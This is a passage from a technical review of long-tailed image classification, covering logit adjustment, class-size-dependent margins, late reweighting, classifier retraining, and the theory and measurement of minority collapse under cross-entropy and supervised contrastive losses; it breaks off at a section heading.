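Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, compared two forms of logit adjustment. The first leaves training alone and subtracts λ log π_y from the score f_y(x) of each class y, where π_y is the class's share of the training set and λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 1 it is equivalent to Buda and colleagues' division. The second method puts the correction into the training loss:

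$$\ell(y, f(x)) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \lambda \log \pi_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x) + \lambda \log \pi_{y'}}}$$

During training with λ = 1, the added terms lower the score for trucks by 4.6 relative to automobiles, so the network has to learn an f that compensates. At test time the terms are removed, and f suits balanced data without further correction. Applying both methods would correct for the imbalance twice.

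Menon and colleagues illustrated the threshold error with two overlapping clouds of points in a plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5% of the points in the first. If each cloud has unit variance, the best classifier for the uneven data misses about 35% of the rare class and under 1% of the common one, a mean error of 18%. Moving the boundary to the midpoint brings the error to 7.9% for each class. The AUC is 97.7 in either case, so the only harm from the imbalance here is a badly placed boundary.

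Photographs are less obliging. Menon and colleagues measured these errors on long-tailed sets, with ρ = 100 for the two CIFAR sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% |
| Correction after training, λ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% |
| Correction after training, best λ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% |
| Correction in the loss, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% |

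Cui and colleagues' balanced CIFAR-10 network had an error of 6.6%, and training on the uneven set adds about 20 percentage points. Correcting after training removes between a fifth and two fifths of that increase, though the upper figure is optimistic because it uses the best λ. On CIFAR-100, the same correction removes only about a tenth of the increase. Threshold error contributes to the increase and is easy to fix, but it seems to be the smaller part, especially when the rarest classes have five images.

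The best λ need not be 1, even though theory favours 1. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) proves that for any other value, minimising the corrected loss does not guarantee the lowest balanced error, even with unlimited data. But real networks are trained on limited data and are often overconfident, which a different λ can offset. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) reports that the class frequencies a network has learned can also differ from the actual frequencies. Estimating the learned frequencies from the model's average predictions raised a retrained classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-LT only from 49.6% to 50.1%.

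Evidence is mixed on whether to correct for class imbalance twice, through both sampling and logit adjustment. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), logit adjustment alone gave 47.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100. Adding class-balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but cut it on the common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell to 45.0%. Bayes' rule predicts this result, since balanced sampling has already removed the class-frequency term. Yet Buda and colleagues found that dividing a network's outputs by the original class frequencies worked particularly well after oversampling. A second correction would help if a network that has memorised its few rare-class images still underrates those classes on new images, as it may.

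### Margins that depend on class size

Logit adjustment starts from the network's probabilities. Large networks usually classify every training image correctly, so many decision boundaries fit the training data equally well. Cao and colleagues started from this fact instead, and asked which boundary should generalise best to a balanced test set.

The margin of an image is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin of a class, γ_j, is the smallest margin among its training images. Cao and colleagues showed that, with high probability, the test error L_j of class j with n_j images obeys

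$$L_j \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma_j}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_j}} + \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n_j}}$$

where C measures the complexity of the network, n is the total number of images and the symbol ≲ hides constant factors. A small class can offset its lack of images with a wide margin. With two classes, however, shifting the boundary widens one margin by exactly as much as it narrows the other. Leaving out the common factor and the second term, the quantity to minimise is

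$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}} \quad \text{with } \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \text{ fixed}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, so each margin should be proportional to n^(−1/4). With 50 trucks and 5,000 automobiles, the trucks' margin should be 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.16 times as wide as the automobiles', which puts 76% of the gap on the trucks' side of the boundary. Compared with a boundary in the middle, this cuts the trucks' term by about a third and doubles the automobiles' much smaller term, so the sum falls by 21%.

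The argument is suggestive but not rigorous, because it minimises an upper bound on the error, which may be far from the error itself. If the true error shrinks faster with n, as it sometimes does, the exponent becomes −1/3 and the trucks' margin should be 4.64 times as wide. The derivation also covers only two classes, though Cao and colleagues applied the formula to more.

Their loss subtracts a margin proportional to n^(−1/4) from the correct class's score before the softmax. At ρ = 100, this lowered the error from 29.6% to 26.7% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and from 36.7% to 33.4% on the step set. Adding a late reweighting of the classes lowered the errors to 23.0% and 23.1%. The best test of the formula is a control that used the same late reweighting but gave every class the same margin. Its errors were 24.9% and 27.7%, so making the margin depend on class size lowered the error by about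 2 points on the long tail and 4.6 on the step set.

Menon and colleagues object that the margin depends only on the image's own class. A truck gets the same margin against automobiles, which are far more common, as against ships, which are nearly as rare. Minimising this loss therefore need not give the lowest balanced error, even with unlimited data. Their results table overstates the lead of logit adjustment over the margin loss. It lists errors of 22.3% for logit adjustment and 26.7% for the margin loss, but they copied the second number from Cao and colleagues, whose ordinary network had an error of 29.6% on the same kind of set, compared with 27.2% for Menon and colleagues' own. Measured against its own baseline, logit adjustment reduced error by 4.8 points and the margin loss by 3.0.

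### Reweighting early and late

The obvious remedy for imbalance is to multiply each image's loss by the inverse of its class size, so that each truck counts as much as 100 automobiles. Cui and colleagues thought this too drastic, because images of a large class overlap and each new one adds less information. They replaced the count n with an effective number,

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

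where β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.9999, 5,000 images count as about 3,935 and 50 images count as almost 50, so each truck weighs 79 times as much as an automobile. At β = 0.99 the factor is only 2.5. With the best settings, their error on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ρ = 100 fell from 29.6% to 25.4%. CIFAR-10 favoured the strong weighting, but on CIFAR-100 it did harm. At ρ = 200, cross-entropy with β = 0.9999 had an error of 74.5%, well above the 65.2% without any weighting.

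Cao and colleagues found that reweighting worked much better when it began late in training. On their CIFAR-10 step set at ρ = 100, applying Cui and colleagues' weights from the start gave an error of 38.1%, slightly worse than training without them. On the CIFAR-100 step set, it raised the error from 61.5% to 78.7%. Training normally for 160 of the 200 epochs, until the learning rate dropped, and only then reweighting reduced the error to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.9% on CIFAR-100. Balanced sampling in the last epochs worked about equally well.

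To find out why, they froze the CIFAR-10 networks just before the learning rate dropped and trained linear classifiers on their representations, using balanced images held out from training. The network trained without any rebalancing had the best representations. Networks that had used reweighting or balanced sampling from the start had worse ones, even though their test errors at that point were similar or slightly lower. So early rebalancing temporarily improves the decision boundary but makes the encoder worse. The balanced probe data strengthens this comparison, but it covers only encoders partway through training on one step-imbalanced dataset.

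Late reweighting helped, although there is reason to expect reweighting to do little once a network fits its training data. If the network classifies every training image correctly and the loss is close to zero, multiplying parts of the loss by 100 does not move the best solution. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* makes this point against class weighting in general. Late reweighting may have helped because practical training stops early and penalises large weights, but Cao and colleagues say they have no full explanation.

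Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, tested the timing of balanced sampling again on CIFAR-100, using the same images and starting weights for every sampling method. At ρ = 100, balanced sampling from the start lowered accuracy on all groups of classes, including the rare ones. Moving gradually from ordinary to balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rare classes from 10.8% to 13.5%, consistently across three random seeds. Overall accuracy hardly changed (39.7% to 40.0%).

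Yuan blames overfitting, whereas Buda and colleagues concluded that oversampling does not make convolutional networks overfit. The two studies differ in how many distinct images the rare classes had. Buda and colleagues' rarest CIFAR-10 classes had 100 images each, while the rarest CIFAR-100 class at ρ = 100 has five. Balanced sampling shows each of those five about 22 times per epoch. Buda and colleagues' conclusion probably holds only when a rare class has some variety.

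### Retraining only the classifier

If rebalancing damages the encoder but helps the decision boundary, it makes sense to apply it to the classifier alone. Kang and colleagues trained the whole network on the uneven data first and then rebalanced only the classifier, and accuracy on the rarest ImageNet-LT classes rose from 7.7% to 27.0%. Buda and colleagues had earlier tried the opposite order, training on rebalanced data and then fine-tuning the last layers on the original uneven data, and found no benefit.

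Kang and colleagues also rebalanced the whole network during training. Accuracy on the rarest classes reached 15.5% with class-balanced sampling and 19.4% with a gradual change from ordinary to balanced sampling. Both were well below the result of ordinary training followed by a new classifier. When the researchers gave each encoder a rebalanced classifier, the encoder trained with ordinary sampling had the best overall accuracy, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' probes.

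Much of the gain did not require new weight directions. Kang and colleagues divided each class's weight vector by a power of its length. This left the directions unchanged and raised overall accuracy from 44.4% to 49.4%. Full retraining reached 49.5%, and learning one scaling factor per class reached 49.9%. The original directions were therefore nearly as useful as retrained ones, and the classifier's main fault was that it favoured common classes.

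Weight length does not always explain a classifier's bias towards common classes. Menon and colleagues trained networks on long-tailed CIFAR with two optimisers, the procedures that update the weights. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, common classes had longer weight vectors, as in Kang and colleagues' networks. Under Adam, the vectors' length was unrelated to class size or they were longer for rare classes, yet the balanced error was comparable. Long weight vectors are therefore one form the bias can take, and normalising them does not help a network trained with Adam.

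Kang and colleagues' experiments show that natural sampling gives a better encoder than balanced sampling, and that the encoder holds information about rare classes that the original classifier fails to use. They do not establish the inference that data imbalance "might not be an issue" in learning good representations, because every encoder learned from the same imbalanced set of images and the results only compare ways of sampling it. Testing whether imbalance harms the encoder would also require Liu and colleagues' controls, an equally large balanced training set and balanced images for the probes. A gain from retraining the classifier does not rule out damage such as minority collapse, where rare classes end up in nearly the same direction.

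Accuracy that retraining fails to recover was not necessarily lost in the encoder, because a linear classifier on fixed representations can fail on rare classes by itself. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) showed this in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. In one simulation, they drew 10,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, 15% of them from the rare class, and fitted the separating boundary with the widest margin. With so many dimensions, the classifier could separate all the training points. On new points, each class's scores followed a bell curve. The training scores followed the same curve, except that the fit had raised every score below the margin to the margin. This affected more than half of the rare class's curve, so perfect training accuracy was much more misleading for that class than for the common one.

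Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern with deer and dogs from CIFAR-10. They fitted only a linear classifier on 512-dimensional representations from a pretrained network, using 555 images, about a tenth of them deer. Accuracy still suffered more on deer, even though the uneven sample could not have damaged the encoder, which was fixed beforehand. In their theory, giving the rare class a wider margin reduces this harm, which supports Cao and colleagues' general idea with a different argument. The theory does not cover how representations form. Neither does *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), which also studies linear classifiers and states that its results have no direct implications for representation learning.

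*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found failures in both the classifier and the representation of networks that identify cell types from gene activity. For two rare types that the networks confused with others, a linear probe beat the best trained classifier in all six combinations of network and cell type. In one combination, the F1 score, which combines missed cells and false alarms, rose from 0.33 to 0.47. In another test, two different losses recovered only 9 and 7 of 116 misplaced cells, a failure the paper traces to the representation.

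Luo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing*, argue that the problem lies in the whole network because common classes take up most of its capacity. They split each weight matrix into a general part and a small extra part, and penalise the extra part for changing the scores of common classes so that it can serve the rare ones. The two parts are merged after training, so the final network is no larger. They report better accuracy on rare classes in several long-tailed benchmarks. The method changes both the encoder and the decision boundary, so the gain could come from either.

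## Theory of where supervised losses place minority classes

Training a new classifier on a frozen encoder can recover some accuracy on rare classes, but it cannot separate two classes whose representations coincide. Theorists have therefore studied where a loss would place the classes if the network could produce any representation. When all classes are equally large, cross-entropy and SupCon both place the classes at the vertices of a regular simplex. When class sizes differ, both losses push rare classes towards each other, though how far depends on settings that theorists usually hold fixed.

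### Cross-entropy and minority collapse

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied step sets with a version of the unconstrained features model. They kept the last layer's weight vectors w, treated the representations h as free variables, and limited the size of both:

$$\min_{w,h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\ell(Wh_{c,i},c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\|w_c\|^2\le E_W,\quad \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}\|h_{c,i}\|^2\le E_H$$

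Here ℓ is cross-entropy, W stacks the C weight vectors, n_c is the number of images in class c and n is the total number of images. The limits E_W and E_H stand in for weight decay, the penalty on large weights in ordinary training. Without them, the network could push the loss towards zero just by making the vectors longer.

Under these limits, more length for one class leaves less for the others. In the step set with five classes of 5,000 images and five of 50, each majority class supplies about 20% of the terms in the loss, and each minority class supplies 0.2%. Using length to separate two minority classes, such as trucks and ships, therefore reduces the loss very little.

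This problem isn't convex, so a search could get stuck in a poor local minimum. Fang and colleagues rewrote it in terms of the inner products between weight vectors and class centres, which makes it convex without changing the minimum if the representation has at least 2C dimensions. They then solved it numerically. As ρ grew, the angle between minority weight vectors shrank, reaching zero at a finite ρ, which they called minority collapse. A collapsed network gives all minority classes the same score on any given image, so it can only guess between two of them, such as truck and ship, even on its training images. Collapse began at a lower ρ when the limits on length were tighter and when there were fewer minority classes.

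A short calculation shows why the threshold can be finite. Start from the collapsed state and try to separate the minority classes. Move each one's weight vector by a small distance s and its representations by t, both in a new direction that belongs to that class, with the new directions adding up to zero. To leading order, the loss on each minority image falls by st. If π is the share of training images in one minority class, the gain per class is πst. The cost is the extra squared length, s² and t², which other classes could have used. Writing κ_W and κ_H for what they would have gained per unit, the net change is

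$$\kappa_W s^2 + \kappa_H t^2 - \pi st$$

This can be negative only if π > 2√(κ_W κ_H). As ρ grows, π goes to zero, but κ_W and κ_H converge to positive values set by the majority classes. Beyond some ρ, the penalty for separating the minority classes exceeds the benefit.

Fang and colleagues proved that the difference between any two minority weight vectors tends to zero as ρ goes to infinity. This is weaker than exact merging at a finite ρ, for which their evidence came from numerical solutions and trained networks. Later theoretical work on classifier networks, such as Hong and Ling's (2024), also finds minority collapse under extreme imbalance.

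### The geometry at finite ratios

Minority collapse depends on the limits on length as well as on ρ. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imbalance Trouble* that, when the penalty on length in cross-entropy training shrinks to zero, the scores follow the same pattern whatever the class sizes. Up to a common scale, each training image gets 1 − 1/C for its own class and −1/C for every other class. The weight vectors and representations are the shortest ones that produce these scores. The penalty includes every image's representation, so it is smallest when common classes have long weight vectors and short representations, and rare classes have the reverse.

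For the step set with five classes of each size, this rule puts two minority weight vectors 96 degrees apart on balanced data, 88 at ρ = 10, 70 at ρ = 100 and 48 at ρ = 1,000. They merge only as ρ goes to infinity. The minority representations, however, don't crowd together; at ρ = 100 they are 103 degrees apart, slightly more than in the simplex. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a new classifier on an unchanged encoder recovers much of the lost accuracy.

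Real training always has some penalty or stops early, so it falls between these two analyses. Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed that the strength of the penalty changes the arrangement when classes are uneven but not when they are balanced. They also found, as Kini and colleagues point out, that networks approach the predicted geometry more slowly as the imbalance grows.

### A lower bound for SupCon

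SupCon has no class weight vectors, so its loss depends only on the representations. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that on balanced data the loss is lowest when each class shrinks to one point and the points form a regular simplex.

For uneven data, Jeong and colleagues derived a lower bound that depends only on the class centres. They set the temperature τ to 1 and assumed that every batch contains every class. The simplest case treats the whole training set as one batch. The derivation has four steps:

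1. For an anchor in class c, rewrite the loss as the logarithm of a fraction. The numerator is the sum of exp(similarity) over all other images, and the denominator is the exponential of the anchor's average similarity to its positives.
2. Replace the similarities within each class by their average. By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so this can only lower the expression. The anchor's own class now contributes exactly n_c − 1 to the fraction.
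3. Replace the average similarity to the positives by 1, its largest possible value. Each of the other classes then contributes at least e⁻¹ times its own term.
4. Average over the anchors in the class. The remaining expression is convex in the anchor's position, so Jensen's inequality lets us put the class centre in the anchor's place.

Writing m_c for the centre of class c, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon}} \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} n_c \log\Big(n_c - 1 + e^{-1}\sum_{k\ne c} n_k\, e^{m_c\cdot m_k}\Big)$$

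The two sides are equal only when all images of each class share one representation. In this model, neural collapse, meaning that each class shrinks to a point, therefore occurs under any imbalance. Imbalance does change where the points lie, and class size enters the formula twice. The n_c in front is the number of anchors, so common classes have more weight in the total. The n_k inside is the number of negatives, so common classes also repel more strongly.

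### Balanced contrastive learning and its simplex claim

*Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2022) dealt with the negatives. In the step set, a truck has 25,200 negatives, and 25,000 of them come from majority classes. BCL averages within each class, so that every class counts once in the denominator:

$$\ell_i^{\text{BCL}} = -\frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_{p}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{m\in k}\exp(z_i\cdot z_m/\tau)}$$

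Here c is the anchor's class and p runs over its positives. For the anchor's own class, the denominator leaves out the anchor and divides by n_c − 1. In practice, n_c and n_k count images in the batch, and BCL adds a learned prototype for every class so that no class is missing from the batch.

The paper also claimed a theorem. If every class appears in every batch, the average BCL loss is at least

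$$\log\Big(1+(C-1)\exp\big(-\tfrac{C}{C-1}\big)\Big)$$

with equality only at the regular simplex. For ten classes this comes to 1.377. If the claim were true, class sizes would no longer affect the best arrangement.

The proof fails near the end, where it applies the bound for balanced data to each anchor separately. That bound holds for an average over equally weighted classes, but a single anchor can have a lower loss. If all airplanes are at one point and the other nine classes are together at the opposite point, an airplane anchor has a loss of log(1 + 9e⁻²) = 0.80, below the bound of 1.377, while an anchor from any other class has a loss of 2.21. On balanced data, this arrangement has a higher average loss than the simplex. But with 5,000 airplanes and 50 images of each other class, airplanes are 92% of the anchors and the average loss is 0.91, well below the simplex's 1.377, even though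 nine classes are indistinguishable.

Jeong and colleagues attribute the error to a use of Jensen's inequality that makes the bound "not tight". The example shows a more serious problem than a loose bound, because the loss falls below the claimed minimum.

### The pair condition

Jeong and colleagues proved that the simplex is not the optimum of SupCon or BCL on any long-tailed distribution with at least three classes. They tested whether a small movement of the class centres away from the simplex could lower the loss. Their argument also covers step-shaped imbalance, since it only needs suitable classes of different sizes.

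The lower bounds for SupCon and BCL have the same form. Let α_i be the weight of class i's anchors, ν_i the weight of class i as a negative, and β_i the weight of the anchor's own class in its denominator. At the simplex, the strength with which the loss pushes classes i and j apart is proportional to

$$F_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_i\nu_j}{\Gamma_i}+\frac{\alpha_j\nu_i}{\Gamma_j},\qquad \Gamma_i=\beta_i+e^{-C/(C-1)}\sum_{k\ne i}\nu_k$$

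The first term comes from anchors in class i, which have class j among their negatives, and the second comes from anchors in class j. Since the centres have fixed length, a push along a centre's own direction does not move it. The other pushes on class i cancel only if F_ij is the same for every other class j.

Now take the step set with five classes of 5,000 and five of 50, which has 25,250 images. With ten classes, e^(−10/9) is 0.329. For SupCon, α and ν are both the class size and β is the class size minus one. So Γ is 4,999 + 0.329 × 20,250 ≈ 11,665 for a majority class and 49 + 0.329 × 25,200 ≈ 8,345 for a minority class. The pushes are

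- 2 × 5,000² / 11,665 ≈ 4,286 between two majority classes,
- 5,000 × 50 × (1/11,665 + 1/8,345) ≈ 51 between a majority and a minority class,
- 2 × 50² / 8,345 ≈ 0.60 between two minority classes.

For BCL, ν and β are 1, so Γ is 3.96 for every class and F_ij is (n_i + n_j)/3.96. The last two columns of the table omit this divisor, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. The last column is for FBCL, Jeong and colleagues' own loss, in which α is also 1.

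| Pair of classes | SupCon | BCL | FBCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and majority | 4,286 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Majority and minority | 51 | 5,050 | 2 |
| Minority and minority | 0.60 | 100 | 2 |

Minority centres move closer together even though all these forces are repulsive, because the ten centres of a simplex add up to zero. Pushing the truck centre away from the five majority centres is therefore the same as pulling it towards the five minority centres. Under SupCon, the majority classes produce a pull of 51 towards each of the other minority centres, while the minority classes' own repulsion is only 0.60. Under BCL, the pull is 5,050 and the repulsion is 100.

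### Fully balanced contrastive learning

BCL balances the negatives but still adds up the loss over all anchors, and 5,000 of those are airplanes for every 50 trucks. Fully balanced contrastive learning (FBCL) averages over the anchors of each class first and then over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FBCL}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\ell_i^{\text{BCL}}$$

The lower bound no longer contains any class size:

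$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FBCL}}\ge\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\log\Big(1+e^{-1}\sum_{k\ne c}e^{m_c\cdot m_k}\Big)$$

Jeong and colleagues proved that only the regular simplex minimises this bound. They applied Jensen's inequality twice, first over the negative classes and then over the anchor classes, to reduce the bound to a function of the average cosine between centres. That average can't be lower than −1/(C − 1), because the squared length of the sum of the centres can't be negative. The minimum equals the value claimed for BCL in the 2022 theorem.

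Both corrections are necessary. If we average SupCon's anchors by class but leave its negatives unchanged, the three pushes in the step set become 0.86, 0.60 and 0.012, and the simplex is still not an equilibrium.

FBCL effectively multiplies each truck's loss by 100 relative to an airplane's, which is ordinary class weighting. The weights matter more here than for cross-entropy. A contrastive loss on unit-length vectors can't reach zero, because no arrangement puts every class as far as possible from every other. The weights therefore determine which classes are less separated. Jeong and colleagues report somewhat higher accuracy for FBCL than for BCL on ImageNet-LT.

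The same change affects how tightly each class contracts during training. Jeong and colleagues split the loss into a part that pulls positives together and a part that spreads images out. In the first part, SupCon and BCL penalise the spread of class c with a coefficient of n_c²/(n(n_c − 1)), which is roughly the class's share of the images. In the step set, this coefficient is 98 times larger for airplanes than for trucks, whereas under FBCL the two coefficients differ by about 2%. Jeong and colleagues could not express the second part in terms of each class's spread, so the overall effect on contraction still has to be tested by experiment.

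### Where the centres end up

The pair condition gives the direction in which the centres start to move from the simplex, but not where they stop. *Neural and Minority Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, by Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, shows how to compute the final arrangement. It covers a broad family of losses in which each anchor has one positive from its own class and negatives drawn at random, so common classes supply more of the negatives.

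Like Jeong and colleagues, they bounded the loss by a function of the class centres. They then rewrote this function in terms of the cosines between the centres. The function is strictly convex in the cosines, and the set of cosine tables that real vectors can produce is convex. The problem therefore has exactly one solution, which standard software can find, and the centres of C classes need only C − 1 dimensions to realise it. This uniqueness means that two classes of the same size must have the same angle to any third class, so a step-imbalanced dataset has at most three different angles, however many classes it contains.

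Nguyen and colleagues took three classes with 70%, 15% and 15% of the images. The solver put the large class 158 degrees from each small one and the small ones 44 degrees apart. In a simplex, every pair would be 120 degrees apart. The solver's angles match a calculation in which negatives come only from the other two classes. If negatives can also come from the anchor's own class, as the theorem assumes, the same calculation gives 141 and 78 degrees. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the solver put both small classes on the same point, opposite the large one. In both cases, trained networks reached nearly the same cosines as the solver.

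They also proved that complete merging must happen when one class is dominant enough and all the others are equally small. Let a be the cosine between the dominant class and each minority class. The cosine between two minority classes is then

$$b=\frac{(C-1)a^2-1}{C-2}$$

so one number fixes the whole arrangement. At the simplex, a and b are both −1/(C − 1). As a falls to −1, b rises to 1. Once the dominant class's share passes a threshold, the loss keeps falling all the way to a = −1, where every minority class sits on one point. The threshold they derived is cautious, and their 90% example merged below it.

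This theorem covers only one majority class. Step sets usually have several, but we can run the same kind of search on Jeong and colleagues' bounds, since those are convex in the cosines too. For the set with five classes of 5,000 and five of 50, the best angles in degrees are:

| Loss | Majority–majority | Majority–minority | Minority–minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, τ = 1 | 104 | 90 | 76 |
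| BCL, τ = 1 | 94 | 112 | 0 |
| SupCon or BCL, τ = 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 81 |
| FBCL, either τ | 96 | 96 | 96 |

At τ = 1, BCL merges all five minority classes whenever ρ exceeds about 12. SupCon keeps them 76 degrees apart, even though its repulsive forces at the simplex were far more unequal. Under SupCon, majority anchors have so few minority negatives that those negatives barely affect them. The majority classes spread out almost as if the minority classes were absent, and the minority classes settle at right angles to them, where even a weak repulsion keeps the minority classes separate. BCL gives each minority class as much weight as a majority class in every majority anchor's denominator. The numerous majority anchors then push the minority classes as far away as possible, which brings them all to a single point. Balancing the negatives without balancing the anchors can therefore reduce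 the separation between minority classes.

The temperature matters at least as much as the choice between SupCon and BCL. At τ = 0.1, the optimal angles for the two losses agree to the nearest degree, and the minority centres are only 15 degrees closer together than in the simplex. Jeong and colleagues write that the value of τ does not affect their theory. This is reasonable for whether the simplex is optimal, but τ does affect how far the optimum is from the simplex. Their benchmark runs used τ = 0.07 and 0.1, and at those values a step-imbalanced dataset like this one gives no reason to expect minority collapse.

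### Non-negative representations

No arrangement of class centres can keep every pair as far apart as that pair could be on its own. Two centres alone would sit 180 degrees apart, but ten can't all be that far from one another, so the loss has to favour some pairs over others.

Kini and colleagues removed the conflict by adding a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, as the network's last step. No pair can then be more than 90 degrees apart, and all pairs can reach that angle at once if the space has at least C dimensions. Kini and colleagues proved that with non-negative representations

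$$\sum_i \ell_i^{\text{sup}}\ \ge\ \sum_c n_c\log\big(n_c-1+(n-n_c)e^{-1}\big)$$

and that the two sides are equal only when each class shrinks to a point and the points form an orthogonal frame. The class sizes still affect the value of the minimum, but not the arrangement that attains it. This holds for a step, a long tail or any other shape. Nguyen and colleagues extended the result to their whole family of losses. The argument works for BCL and FBCL as well, since both losses rise whenever two centres move closer together.

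Adding a ReLU slightly reduces the separation between classes, by about 6 degrees per pair for ten classes and by less as the number of classes grows. But it is a simpler change than a new loss and doesn't require knowing the class frequencies.

### From the theorems to real training

All these results treat the representations as free variables, so the optimum doesn't depend on which classes look alike. The theorems also don't prove that training reaches the optimum. There is reason to doubt that it does for SupCon, because in the step set at τ = 1, merging all five minority classes would raise the average loss by less than 0.0001 above its minimum. Because this difference is so small, the starting weights, the images and the length of training could easily determine where the minority classes end up.

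Most of the theorems also assume that every batch contains every class. Kini and colleagues showed why this matters using three images from three classes. If each batch contains only two images, its loss is lowest when their representations point in opposite directions, but three vectors can't all be opposite to each other. With non-negative representations, the loss on each batch is lowest when the two vectors are at right angles, which is possible for all three pairs at once. Even then, the orthogonal frame is the only solution under two conditions. Shared batches must link all images of a class, directly or through other images of that class, and every pair of classes must appear together in at least one batch. A fixed division of the step set into small batches would break the first condition for trucks, because trucks in different batches would never be compared. Reshuffling in every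 epoch helps. Kini and colleagues also proposed adding the same small set of images, one per class, to every batch, which guarantees both conditions.

FBCL also depends on the batches because in practice it averages over the classes that supply anchors in the current batch, so an absent class gets no weight. With random batches of 256 from the step set, about 40% of batches contain a truck, while practically all contain an airplane. The effective weights of the two classes therefore differ by a factor of 2.5, far less than 100. On ImageNet-LT, a class with 5 images appears in about 1% of such batches and a class with 1,280 in 94%. The ratio between their weights falls from 256 to roughly 85, so most of the imbalance in the anchors remains. The class prototypes in BCL and FBCL don't correct this imbalance, because they serve as positives and negatives but not as anchors. Jeong and colleagues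 suggest using the prototypes of rare classes as anchors too, but have not tested it.

A simplex of C classes needs at least C − 1 dimensions, and an orthogonal frame needs C. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have few enough classes to meet both requirements, and Jeong and colleagues' 1,024-dimensional vectors are just large enough for the thousand classes of ImageNet-LT. Those vectors are far too small for the 8,142 species in iNaturalist 2018, so the simplex that FBCL is designed to produce can't exist there. The theorems don't establish what happens to rare classes in that case.

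The theorems describe only the vectors that enter the loss for training images. If two minority classes merge on the training set, a classifier that uses those vectors can't tell them apart, but well-separated training centres don't guarantee that new images will fall near the centre of their class. In networks with a projection head, the encoder's representation may still separate classes whose projected vectors merge.

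## Measurements of feature geometry in trained networks

The theorems predict how each loss will arrange the classes if the network can place its vectors anywhere. To test these predictions, researchers train real networks for a long time and measure the angles between their weight vectors or class centres. Some have also measured accuracy on new images to see whether a more symmetric arrangement helps with rare classes.

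### Merging weight vectors under cross-entropy

In 2021, Fang and colleagues tested their prediction that the classifier's weight vectors for the minority classes merge into one. They trained VGG and ResNet networks, two common convolutional designs, on step sets made from CIFAR-10 and from FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing with 6,000 training images each. They kept three, five or seven of the ten classes large. As the imbalance ratio ρ rose, the average cosine between minority weight vectors rose towards 1, which would mean they point in the same direction. The vectors merged at a lower ρ when more of the classes were large and when weight decay was stronger, as the team had predicted.

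For a VGG network with seven large classes, the predicted and observed merging points agreed closely. However, class sizes alone were not enough to make the prediction. The theory also needs limits on the lengths of the vectors, and Fang and colleagues took these limits from the trained networks.

In ResNet-18, the minority vectors merged only at extreme imbalance ratios. With seven majority classes, the cosine between minority vectors reached 1 at ρ = 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and ρ = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leave one and two training images per minority class, respectively. Complete merging is therefore unlikely to explain much of a ResNet's error at the ratios of 10 to 200 usual for long-tailed CIFAR. However, even before they merged, the minority vectors were closer together than the majority vectors.

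Fang and colleagues also measured how imbalance affects test accuracy when the number of minority-class images is fixed. Each minority class had five CIFAR-10 images (six for FashionMNIST), and each majority class had either the same number or 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the minority classes was lower when the majority classes were larger, despite the additional training data.

Merging alone can't explain this drop. If three minority classes merged completely but the network still separated them from the majority classes, its accuracy on them would be one third. ResNet-18 had 5.5% accuracy on the three minority classes of FashionMNIST at ρ = 1,000, so most of its errors must be minority images assigned to majority classes. These could be the threshold errors that logit adjustment corrects.

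Their oversampling experiment shows more clearly that more equal angles in training don't always mean higher test accuracy. According to their theory, repeating each minority image ρ times makes all the angles equal again, and in trained networks the minority vectors did spread apart as the number of repetitions rose. On FashionMNIST at ρ = 1,000, they tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 repetitions. The best setting raised VGG's accuracy on five minority classes from 20.3% to 57.2%, but 1,000 was not the best setting in any of the six combinations of network and class split. Each minority class had only six images, and repeating them can restore the angles without giving the network any information about other images in the class.

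### Right angles in networks trained with SupCon

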